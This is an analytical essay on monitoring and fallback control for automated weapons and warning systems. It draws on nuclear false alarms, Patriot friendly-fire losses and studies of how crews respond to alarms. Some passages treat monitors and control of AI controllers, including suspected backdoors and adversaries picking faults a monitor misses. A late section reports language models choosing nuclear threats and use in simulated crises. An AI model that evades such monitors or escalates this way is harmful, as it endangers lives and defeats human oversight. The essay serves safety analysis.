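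The rule for returning control matters as much as the rule for taking it away. If both use the same threshold, control can switch back and forth when the score hovers near it, which engineers call chattering. Each switch takes time, and alternating between two controllers can be unstable even if each is stable on its own. Nesti and colleagues list several remedies. Hysteresis uses a different threshold in each direction, so the monitor might take control away when its score rises above 5 and return it only when the score falls below 2. Blending combines both controllers' commands and gradually changes how much each contributes. Blending suits steering better than a decision to fire, and Jäger and colleagues warn that conflicting commands can cancel each other out.

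A dwell time, which is a minimum time between changes, also prevents chattering. It has to be longer than the last change takes to show its effect. In *Taming the Agentic RAN* (2026), a program that settles conflicts between AI agents on a mobile network waits at least 8 seconds between changes because the full loop from observation to effect takes about 7. Most of that delay is the agents' 5-second working cycle. The experiment's software will not start if the dwell time is too short.

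None of these rules is suitable after a suspected compromise, because good behaviour for ten minutes or ten days doesn't show that a backdoor has gone. Control should return to the controller only after engineers have found the cause and restored software from before the tampering. If the monitor can't distinguish a malfunction from a compromise, somebody has to decide how long to go without the controller, and an adversary may have provoked the switch to put it out of use.

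### A monitor with known error rates

Simplex proofs usually assume that the monitor detects the system's true condition. Kaczmarek (2026), in *A Neuromorphic Safety Monitor for Verifiable Runtime Assurance in Stochastic Control Loops*, drops that assumption. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor whose miss rate, false-alarm rate and distribution of delays are measured, and derives an upper limit on the risk of failure over a fixed period.

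A simplified calculation for the battery, which is not Kaczmarek's own formula, shows how these measurements combine:

risk per raid ≤ c(m + l + b) + fb

Suppose the controller has a 2% chance of failing during the raid (c), the monitor has a 5% chance of missing the failure (m), the alarm has a 10% chance of coming too late (l), the crew has a 2% chance of failing even after taking over in time (b), and the chance of a false alarm is 5% (f). The limit for one missile is then 0.44%, compared with 2% for a battery with no monitor. Lateness contributes more than misses do, and it depends on how often the delay exceeds 30 seconds. An average delay of 20 seconds would fit comfortably in the timeline above but wouldn't show how often that happens.

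With eight missiles the result reverses, because the crew can't stop them all and b is 100%. The controller still fails in 2% of raids, and false alarms remove a working controller in almost 5% more, so automatic switching raises the risk that a missile gets through from 2% to about 7%. For a raid of that size, the monitor should alert the crew or hold individual actions instead.

Wan and colleagues derive a related limit for a checker that approves actions one at a time. The chance of a violation is at most the chance that the permitted list contains an unsafe action, summed over all steps, plus the remaining risk in the fallback's design. If the chance of an unsafe action on the list is 1 in 10,000 per step, 160 steps contribute 1.6% to the limit. The limit holds for any controller that cannot bypass the checker.

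A measured miss rate may not hold for a new version of the controller. If an update removes the faults that the monitor was good at catching, the monitor may miss a larger share of the remaining ones, even though the controller has improved. Engineers therefore have to test the controller and monitor together after each update. The measured rate also describes faults that occur by chance, whereas an adversary can choose a fault that the monitor misses.

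### How people respond to alarms

If the response depends on a person, the chance that a problem gets a response is the monitor's detection rate multiplied by the chance that the person acts on the alarm. Psychologists distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (carrying on while it is silent). Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students perform a tracking task while they monitored a second system with an automated aid. Aids prone to false alarms harmed overall performance more than aids prone to misses did. False alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to reduce only reliance.

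People also adjust to how often an alarm is right. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90% of participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. The other 10% responded to nearly all or nearly none. By the previous section's figures, only about 1 in 3,100 of the battery monitor's alarms is real. A crew that responded at that rate would ignore nearly all of them. Laboratories test alarms that are far more reliable than this, but the finding suggests that a correctly calculated threshold can still be useless because the crew ignores the alarms.

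Trained people don't always react this way. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System*, examined 495 alerts that warned US air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Nearly half were false, but they found no sign that controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. Air traffic controllers can look at the radar and judge a conflict for themselves, often before the alert. A crew that receives an alarm about its AI may have no comparable way to check the alarm.

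The opposite danger is automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI could therefore make novices trust it more without making them better at spotting the AI's errors.

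The survey participants had no training on the system, no commander and no responsibility for a real aircraft. It isn't obvious whether this made them trust the AI more or less than a real crew would. Training may teach a crew where its controller fails, and the US Military Academy participants mentioned earlier were less susceptible to automation bias than the public. But a crew that has watched a controller work correctly for two years may trust it more than an outsider would. Laboratory participants can also see dozens of faults in an hour, while a crew may never have seen one. Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people accept an AI's advice, not whether they stop using a trusted AI when a second machine reports that it is faulty. The investigations of Patriot crews' decisions come closer to real conditions, but they cover only a few events.

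Armed forces could get better evidence from drills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends periodically activating the fallback for civilian AI systems. If a battery's officers did this without notice during exercises, and sometimes raised deliberate false alarms, they could measure how often the crew responds and whether it really needs 70 seconds to take over.

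## What does the record of nuclear warning show?

The fullest public record of people acting on doubtful machine warnings comes from the United States in 1979 and 1980. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the system worked and counts its false indications. The system's computers ran conventional software, so any lesson for AI comes from older automation.

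Infrared satellites detected the heat of burning rocket motors, and ground radars tracked the missiles. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's and that of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to all four posts.

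Officers assessed suspicious data in conferences at three levels. Duty officers held the first, senior commanders joined the second, and the third included the president.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The routine conferences were held after natural heat sources, other harmless events and planned changes to the sensors. The 147 possible threats averaged about two a week, and none was an attack. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, lists a third threat assessment conference for 1980 because it counts the repeat failure of 6 June.

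NORAD officials thought that computers or communications equipment produced a false indication two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these before June 1980. Although the command had detailed counts of what its sensors detected, it therefore had no baseline for its message equipment when that equipment failed.

### November 1979: a test on the live display

On 9 November 1979, the command posts' warning displays showed a mass attack, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of declassified memos, Defense Secretary Harold Brown gave President Carter the official explanation that a simulated attack had passed from a test into the live display.

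Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. According to Brown, the officers conclusively judged the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes from the first test data to NORAD's assessment, so the two figures may cover different intervals.

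During those minutes, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) also reports that software NORAD was testing sent the simulated attack to the live display, and that the command could never reproduce the exact failure. This corrects the popular story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. Kimball (2019) writes that US bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown wrote in his memo that no nuclear forces did. The memo is closer to the events, although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president.

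A monitor with a baseline of missile counts would have raised an alarm, but it would also have raised one in a real attack. A monitor that looked for unrealistic patterns would probably have raised no alarm, because the displays showed the signature of an all-out attack (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*). A useful monitor would have compared NORAD's display with the direct sensor data, as the officers did, and could have done so in seconds.

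A written limit could have stopped the error even earlier. After the incident, the Pentagon banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. NORAD had previously asked for a separate test computer, but its request failed for lack of money. The facility it later got cost $16 million, according to GAO. Procedures alone are a weak safeguard here. Before another NORAD test in the 1980s, every participant had 72 hours' notice, but an operator in Australia still put a switch in the wrong position, according to a record in the National Security Archive. A monitor should therefore check the connection itself as well as the paperwork.

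### June 1980: a faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. NORAD told SAC that it saw none. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles and, soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles that had all supposedly landed, according to a document in the National Security Archive.

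Hart and Goldwater found that every command post rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different posts saw different numbers. Ending the response took longer. The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper, puts the episode at roughly half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference partly to make sure that everyone knew there was no attack. The conference set off a standard procedure in the Pacific, where an airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

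The fault was in equipment that put NORAD's results into messages. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A failing chip probably replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its own staff couldn't see the error. On 6 June engineers recreated the computer configuration of 3 June to find the cause. The false missile counts returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again. Later tests never made the suspected chip fail, so the diagnosis isn't certain.

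A simple behavioural monitor would have caught this false alarm. The sensors reported zero missiles and the outgoing message reported 200, which breaks the most basic rule for a message processor, that its output must match its input. The report of 220 landed missiles also broke a physical limit, because an intercontinental missile flies for about 30 minutes and the satellites should have detected each launch. A monitor that kept records might have prevented the alert, since a smaller version of the same error had occurred on 28 May.

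NORAD then built much of this monitor. It added software that traced each message from input to output, a display of outgoing messages, and a line test that no longer resembled an attack warning. These changes addressed one fault, but others remained. GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, noted that false events had not stopped.

### September 1983: satellites without confirmation

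In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) credits a duty officer who doubted the warning with stopping a retaliatory launch. The more detailed account relies largely on the later recollections of that officer, Stanislav Petrov. In that account, the satellites reported five missiles, Petrov doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few, and ground radars showed nothing. The usual explanation is that the satellites mistook sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

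This evidence is much weaker than the American record because there is no comparable public investigation and no reliable timings. Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, so the claim that he alone prevented a launch assumes that everyone above him would have accepted the satellite warning.

The error in this case would have been harder for a monitor to detect. If the usual explanation is right, the software processed misleading light as its designers intended, so comparing its output with its input would have revealed no fault. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might have flagged the angle of the sun, but only if earlier data had covered that angle poorly. Radar could not contradict the satellites until real missiles would have had time to rise above the horizon. Until then, a monitor could accurately have reported only that the warning was unconfirmed.

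Petrov's reasoning about five missiles isn't a safe rule for a monitor either. It assumes that an enemy would begin a war with many more missiles, and an enemy who knew the rule could launch only five at first.

### Why "always" and "never" pull in opposite directions

Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use, and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma. The dilemma also applies to the threshold at which a warning system reports an attack. A low threshold reduces the risk of missing an attack that could destroy the forces and the leaders before they respond, but it increases the risk of a false warning that could lead to a launch.

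SAC had reason to set a low threshold for raising its alert status in 1980. It had kept some bombers in the air in earlier decades, but by then they waited on the ground. According to a June 1980 Pentagon memo in the National Security Archive, their alert status therefore had to rise on any warning, however unlikely it was to be real. Later steps, which required more evidence and more senior people, guarded against a mistaken attack. This matches the arrangement of several thresholds described earlier, in which crews start engines on weak evidence because they can switch them off again.

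After June 1980, SAC raised its first threshold. It would change its posture only if NORAD expressed medium or high confidence in the warning or direct sensor data supported it. This reduces needless alerts but uses up some of the few minutes the bombers have to escape.

Critics doubt that the early steps are as harmless as they look. Scott Sagan argues, in a history of these incidents summarised by the National Security Archive, that officers might have launched bombers or gone further if relations with Moscow had been tense or if Soviet missile tests had coincided with the error. Bruce Blair argues that the safeguards weakened in the late 1970s, when US plans came to include launching missiles while an attack was under way but not yet confirmed. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and raise their own, and a US official could only hope that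 Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people at every step had judged the data correctly. That is a fair description of June 1980, but a few incidents in peacetime are little evidence of what the same people would do in a crisis. The senators asked, but did not answer, whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a run of erroneous data.

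### When two kinds of sensor must agree

Hart and Goldwater call the use of two physical phenomena, heat and radar reflection, a critical feature of the warning system. Suppose each sensor gives a false warning in 1 of 1,000 checks and misses 1% of attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance that both give a false warning in the same check is

0.001 × 0.001 = 1 in 1,000,000

A rule that requires agreement pays for this with more misses, because it fails if either sensor does:

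1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

Suppose that 1% of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects both. The shared cause produces a joint false warning in 10 of every million checks (0.01 × 0.001). The remaining independent errors add about one more, so the joint rate is about 11 times what it would be if all errors were independent.

| Rule | False warnings per million checks | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
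| One sensor is enough, and there is only one | 1,000 | 1% |
| Either of two sensors is enough | 1,999 | 0.01% |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 1 | 1.99% |
| Both must agree, 1% of errors shared | 11 | 1.98% |

At 1,600 checks a year, about the number of display conferences in 1979, the agreement rule would produce a joint false warning once every 625 years if the sensors' errors were independent, and once every 57 years with the shared cause. The error rates are invented, but the comparison shows why engineers gain more from removing a small shared cause than from improving either sensor.

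The shared cause of the false warnings in 1979 and 1980 was in NORAD's equipment, which received data from both satellites and radars. These sensors detected no attack, but the equipment reported one. Comparing sensors can catch only errors that arise before their data are combined. The other command posts found the errors because some of the sensor data reached them by a separate route.

The agreement rule can also fail during a real attack. Missiles from submarines could destroy radars early on, and a destroyed radar's failure to report would then look like disagreement. A force can reduce this problem by letting either sensor trigger reversible steps and requiring both for anything irreversible.

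### What happens when one AI reads both sensors

An AI that combines satellite and radar data could miss fewer attacks. Suppose a faint heat source and a weak radar return are each 30 times as likely during an attack as otherwise. If they are independent, seeing both is 900 times as likely during an attack. But both signals might fall below their sensors' thresholds, and a rule that only counts the sensors that pass their thresholds would then discard this evidence.

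But the AI that combines the sensor data can then cause false warnings itself. If its own errors produce a false warning in 10 of every million checks, the combined rate is at least that high, however good the sensors are. The AI may also learn to treat ambiguous radar returns as missiles whenever the satellite reports a launch. The radar would then no longer be an independent check, and a single confidence score of 97% would not show this.

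Training data are a further problem, because no full-scale nuclear attack has ever occurred and developers would have to train the AI on simulated ones. The false data of November 1979 came from such a simulation. An AI that took the displayed data as input might have classified the test as a perfect example of an attack.

A monitor for a fused system therefore needs each sensor's uncombined data, by a route that bypasses the AI. It can then apply the old agreement rule with simple software and show the crew when the result conflicts with the AI's. This keeps the independent check without giving up what the AI can find in weak signals.

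### The dispute over AI in nuclear command

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, identify two camps. One, which includes Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, and Cox and Williams, argues that AI can be stabilising. Earlier and more accurate detection could give leaders more time to consider a response. Chris McGuire, a former US official, likewise told ChinaTalk that AI would be hugely beneficial to early warning.

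Chyba, Johnson and Futter argue that fast automated decisions could let a crisis escalate before people can step in. According to Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Johnson also worries that opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that nuclear rivals send each other. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) raises the related problem that people can't be certain an AI's assessment is correct if they don't know how it was reached. The officers of June 1980 could name three things wrong with their displays because the displays gave them details to check, which an unexplained score would not have done.

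The American cases partly support the optimists. In 1979 the contradictory evidence was available within a minute, but the official judgment took about six minutes. Software that compared the warning with that evidence could have saved several minutes, though it wouldn't have needed machine learning. The time saved helps only if leaders use it to deliberate, and they might instead respond sooner.

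Some of the disagreement arises because people are discussing different systems. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI trained on Cold War doctrine might have launched weapons in 1983 if leaders had given it the decision. McGuire would answer that nobody should give it that decision. But an advisory AI could still determine what the president does in a crisis if there were only six minutes to decide.

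Governments may also have a reason to let an automated system launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and two samples of the public about a hypothetical future Russian invasion of Estonia. They found some evidence, though not consistent across the studies, that a nuclear threat is more credible or effective if an automated system would carry it out. They don't recommend such systems, and respondents in the public samples thought them more likely to cause accidental nuclear use.

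The errors of 1979 and 1980 suggest that it is reasonable to add an AI alongside the direct sensor feeds, but replacing the feeds with an AI would remove the check that exposed both errors.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Payne, a professor at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another in simulated nuclear crises. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports nuclear signalling in 95% of games and strategic nuclear threats in 76%. These percentages match 20 and 16 of 21 games, and the figures for individual models match a total of 14 games per model. The article's opening sentence gives 95% as the rate of launched strikes, a stronger claim than the "signalling" in its main text.

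Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games and made strategic threats in 64%, but it never began an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 79% and escalated to all-out war in 14%. No model chose accommodation or surrender. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent comply and usually led it to escalate. GPT-5.2 was relatively restrained when a scenario had no end date, but it escalated sharply under a deadline.

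The samples are too small to rank the models on the worst outcome. It occurred in two of GPT-5.2's 14 games (14%), which is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 43%. Claude's rate could be as high as about 20%, even though the outcome occurred in none of its 14 games.

The results also can't serve as a baseline for a fielded system. The models were general-purpose commercial products that their developers have since replaced. They chose a country's strategy, whereas the documented nuclear uses of AI are in detection and network security. They had no human staff to question them, and their opponents were other models. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that the fear of AI launching weapons, which the study added to, draws attention away from more realistic threats.

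The deadline effect is more useful to an auditor because it suggests that a model's behaviour in calm, open-ended tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour under time pressure, which is when a nuclear command would need the model. An armed force that used a language model to advise on a crisis would therefore need separate baselines for scenarios with and without a deadline. A common set of scenarios would make versions of a model easier to compare. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation, so it could also show whether a model that escalates in a crisis is equally aggressive in peacetime decisions.

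## What does the record of air and missile defence show?

During the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, officers had a few minutes to check the alarm and a second route to the sensor data. Air-defence crews often have neither, and their errors have killed people. The best-documented cases involve American Patriot batteries during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Patriot, like the nuclear warning computers, ran conventional software rather than AI.

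### Two aircraft and two different errors

The Patriot batteries were in the region to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, found that the batteries' operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

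The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado in March 2003. The aircraft was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Baghdad. Its transponder had failed, but the two airmen didn't know because a power failure had also disabled the cockpit warning light. As the aircraft descended rapidly from 23,000 feet, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery fired, killing both men. The Patriot crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, so it couldn't ask headquarters about friendly aircraft.

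The Times reports that the crew has 60 seconds to decide. John Hawley, a psychologist who led the US Army's study of the crews, puts it at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for designing systems around the people who operate them.) The two figures may be counted from different moments, because a crew can't question a classification until the system displays it.

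Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode without firing until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which gave people another chance to check the target. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next loss. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. A battalion officer gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the pilot was killed.

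In an earlier report, Hawley wrote that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the later version, the system reported an object that didn't exist, and the interceptor then found the F/A-18. If the later version is right, a monitor that compared the F/A-18's motion with its label would have found nothing wrong, because the label belonged to a track that didn't correspond to any aircraft. Neither version is certain, because the Defense Science Board cautions that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes of these incidents.

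### Why a check against the specification would have raised no alarm

As far as the public record shows, the Patriot software did what its designers had specified in both cases. The RAF inquiry found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. It said the criteria should be "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a separate US Central Command (CENTCOM) investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence, within its procedures and rules of engagement.

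The actual criteria aren't public, but invented figures show why their breadth matters. Suppose an enemy fires one anti-radiation missile for every 41,000 friendly sorties, about the number the coalition flew in 2003.

| Criteria | Missiles that match | Friendly sorties that match | Chance that a match is a missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 90% | 1 in 100,000 | 69% |
| Broad | 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% |

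The broad criteria miss fewer missiles, but they also match 41 friendly aircraft in the campaign. A working transponder would usually protect those aircraft. The Tornado had lost that protection, and its steep descent towards an airfield near the battery apparently resembled an attack closely enough to meet the criteria. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, so every track that Patriot classified as one was a false warning.

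The standards of expected behaviour described earlier would have given different results for the two losses.

| Monitor's check | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the action follow the written rules? | No alarm, because the track met the criteria | No alarm, because a ready launcher in automatic mode fires by design |
| Is the motion physically possible? | Probably no alarm | An alarm only if the false track moved impossibly |
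| Is the classification unusual under the baseline? | An alarm, but a real missile would cause one too | Probably no alarm, because Iraq was firing ballistic missiles |
| Does independent information agree? | An alarm, if the monitor had the Tornado's flight plan | An alarm, if a second radar covered the same area |

Only independent information would have given the crews a good reason to hold fire, and they had little of it. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, airborne radar aircraft and Aegis ships could not reliably exchange tracks or tell which tracks referred to the same object. A battery could be "very much alone", and in some cases even its link to battalion headquarters was weak. An American pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

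The commanders wanted no launcher to fire without an explicit order to engage, and a written rule saying so could have prevented the second loss. The software had no such rule. In automatic mode it fired unless somebody stopped it, and operators could influence its logic at only a few points. Hawley traces this mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or friendly fighters to hit.

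### The evidence that existed before the war

The Defense Science Board was not surprised that the identification system performed badly, because many training exercises had shown the same thing, but it was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Hawley found that a series of operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying tracks. The Army didn't fully correct this in software upgrades or tell crews about it in training. It assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, and no one tested whether they could.

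A periodic behavioural audit could have replaced this scattered evidence with measured error rates. Auditors could have replayed thousands of tracks from known friendly aircraft, removed the transponder replies from some, and counted how many the software labelled as missiles. They would not have needed any data about Iraqi weapons. They could also have shown crews the wrong labels and measured how many they rejected within 10 seconds.

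Such an audit might not have changed anything. According to Hawley, people involved in the programme tended to dismiss poor human performance in tests as a training problem to fix later, and these problems mostly went unfixed. He had written a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on the automatic mode, and a senior member of the Army's investigation told him that it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. An audit therefore needs someone with the authority to restrict the system when the results are bad.

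### What the 18% figure measures

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, so Hawley gives a friendly-fire rate of 2/11, or 18%. (In his 2017 essay, he describes all 11 as ballistic-missile engagements, which doesn't fit the Tornado.) Because there were so few cases, the 95% range for the underlying rate is wide, from about 2% to 52%. Even that range holds only if the engagements were independent, but the F/A-18 was lost partly because of the response to the Tornado shootdown.

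The figure also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires, so it can change even when the software and crews stay the same. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two errors would have given a rate of about 2%. If Iraq had fired none, the rate would have been 100%.

Two losses in 41,000 friendly sorties is a rate of one in 20,500. The Defense Science Board also counts each time one of about 60 Patriot fire units could have observed a friendly aircraft, and puts the total in the millions. If there were two million such opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two wrong engagements.

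An auditor needs both measures. The share of engagements shows how far to trust a recommendation to fire in a particular war. The rate per sortie is a better measure of the system itself and is easier to compare between campaigns, although it still depends on routes, jamming and how many transponders work.

### Whether more human control is the answer

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control of the system's major actions. It argued that the automatic protocol suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a campaign with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system, neither of which depends on a crew's judgment.

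Hawley agreed in 2007 but had become more sceptical by 2017. He argued that people are very bad at supervising an automated system for long periods and then intervening correctly. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley considered an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be fully automated in practice, whatever its official control mode. By that standard, Patriot was a controller even when the crew formally decided whether to fire.

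The crews' behaviour looks like automation bias, but it doesn't show that soldiers are naturally prone to it, because the Army had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Better training could therefore help, particularly if it shows crews wrong classifications and teaches them how to check for them.

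After the war, the Army revised the software and added a coordination centre at battalion headquarters to give decision-makers a better picture. When it tested these changes in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network links, were still too frequent. Hawley thought the test unit's inadequate training had compromised the results, so they can't show how well the new arrangement would have worked with a capable crew. Later training taught operators to question the system's classifications, though he reported in 2017 that courses had not become much longer.

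### Faults outside the classifier

Three other shootdowns exposed faults that a monitor reading only the controller's classifications could miss.

In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards the ship. To catch such an error, a monitor has to compare the crew's reports with the system's recordings. Hawley notes that although specialists discussed the incident widely, the Army's assessments of how crews worked with Patriot never mentioned it.

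In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 soon after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's civil aviation authority found that the operators had failed to realign their system with north after moving it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport could therefore seem to approach from a threatening direction. Iran was investigating its own armed forces, and Canada and Ukraine criticised the report as incomplete. If the finding is right, a monitor could have detected the error with a simple calibration check, by comparing the first few airliners on the display with their known departure routes and finding that all of them were rotated by the same angle.

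In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18F for a threat and shot it down as it returned to its aircraft carrier. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's command investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment behind the error. Such problems build up before any single decision looks wrong. An auditor can track equipment faults and missed exercises over months, and a commander can reduce the system's authority when too many accumulate.

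### The cost of missing an attack

Restricting a battery can leave people undefended. After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units could engage only with specific permission, which often takes longer to get than a ballistic missile attack allows. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came.

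Patriot had performed well against missiles until then. The Defense Science Board counts eight successes in nine engagements and calls the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. Nine engagements are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about a third. Still, judging Patriot only by the two friendly aircraft it shot down would ignore the people it protected.

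On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. Radar did not detect it and no alarm sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), which draws on an Associated Press report. A more sensitive classification threshold would not have helped, because there was no track to classify. The Army's investigation assigned no blame and stated that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties. Outsiders can't easily judge that claim, because the Army's report runs to nearly 400 pages and is heavily redacted, as CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* notes. A survivor has asked Congress for an independent inquiry.

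When there is a track, self-defence rules can lower the threshold for firing. They give more weight to the harm from failing to stop a real attack, since an anti-radiation missile could kill the crew and destroy the radar that protects everyone behind it. They also let the crew fire without asking a headquarters that might know where friendly aircraft are. The crew may therefore fire on weaker evidence while also having less information.

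Under the broad criteria in the invented example, a match is 990 times as likely for a missile as for a friendly aircraft (0.99 ÷ 0.001), but friendly sorties outnumber missiles by 41,000 to one. By the earlier rule for comparing harms, firing on a match alone makes sense only if missing a missile is more than about 41 times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. Under the narrow criteria, it makes sense even if missing a missile is only about half as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The RAF inquiry also found that the American rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop the system from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile.

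### Three F-15s over Kuwait

The day after the drone strike, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement gave no cause for the friendly fire and didn't specify whether it came from the ground or the air.

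Early rumours were that a ground-based system such as Patriot had shot down the US F-15s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later cited people familiar with the episode who said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was probably responsible. An unverified video appears to show a Kuwaiti fighter hitting an F-15E at close range, probably with a heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told TWZ that he had no idea how anyone could make this mistake (*Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, 2026). He speculated that a ground controller might have misdirected the pilot, but thought even that barely plausible.

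Months later, in late September, Valduga (2026) wrote in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that the available information still didn't fully explain the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses based on CENTCOM's report but gives no cause.

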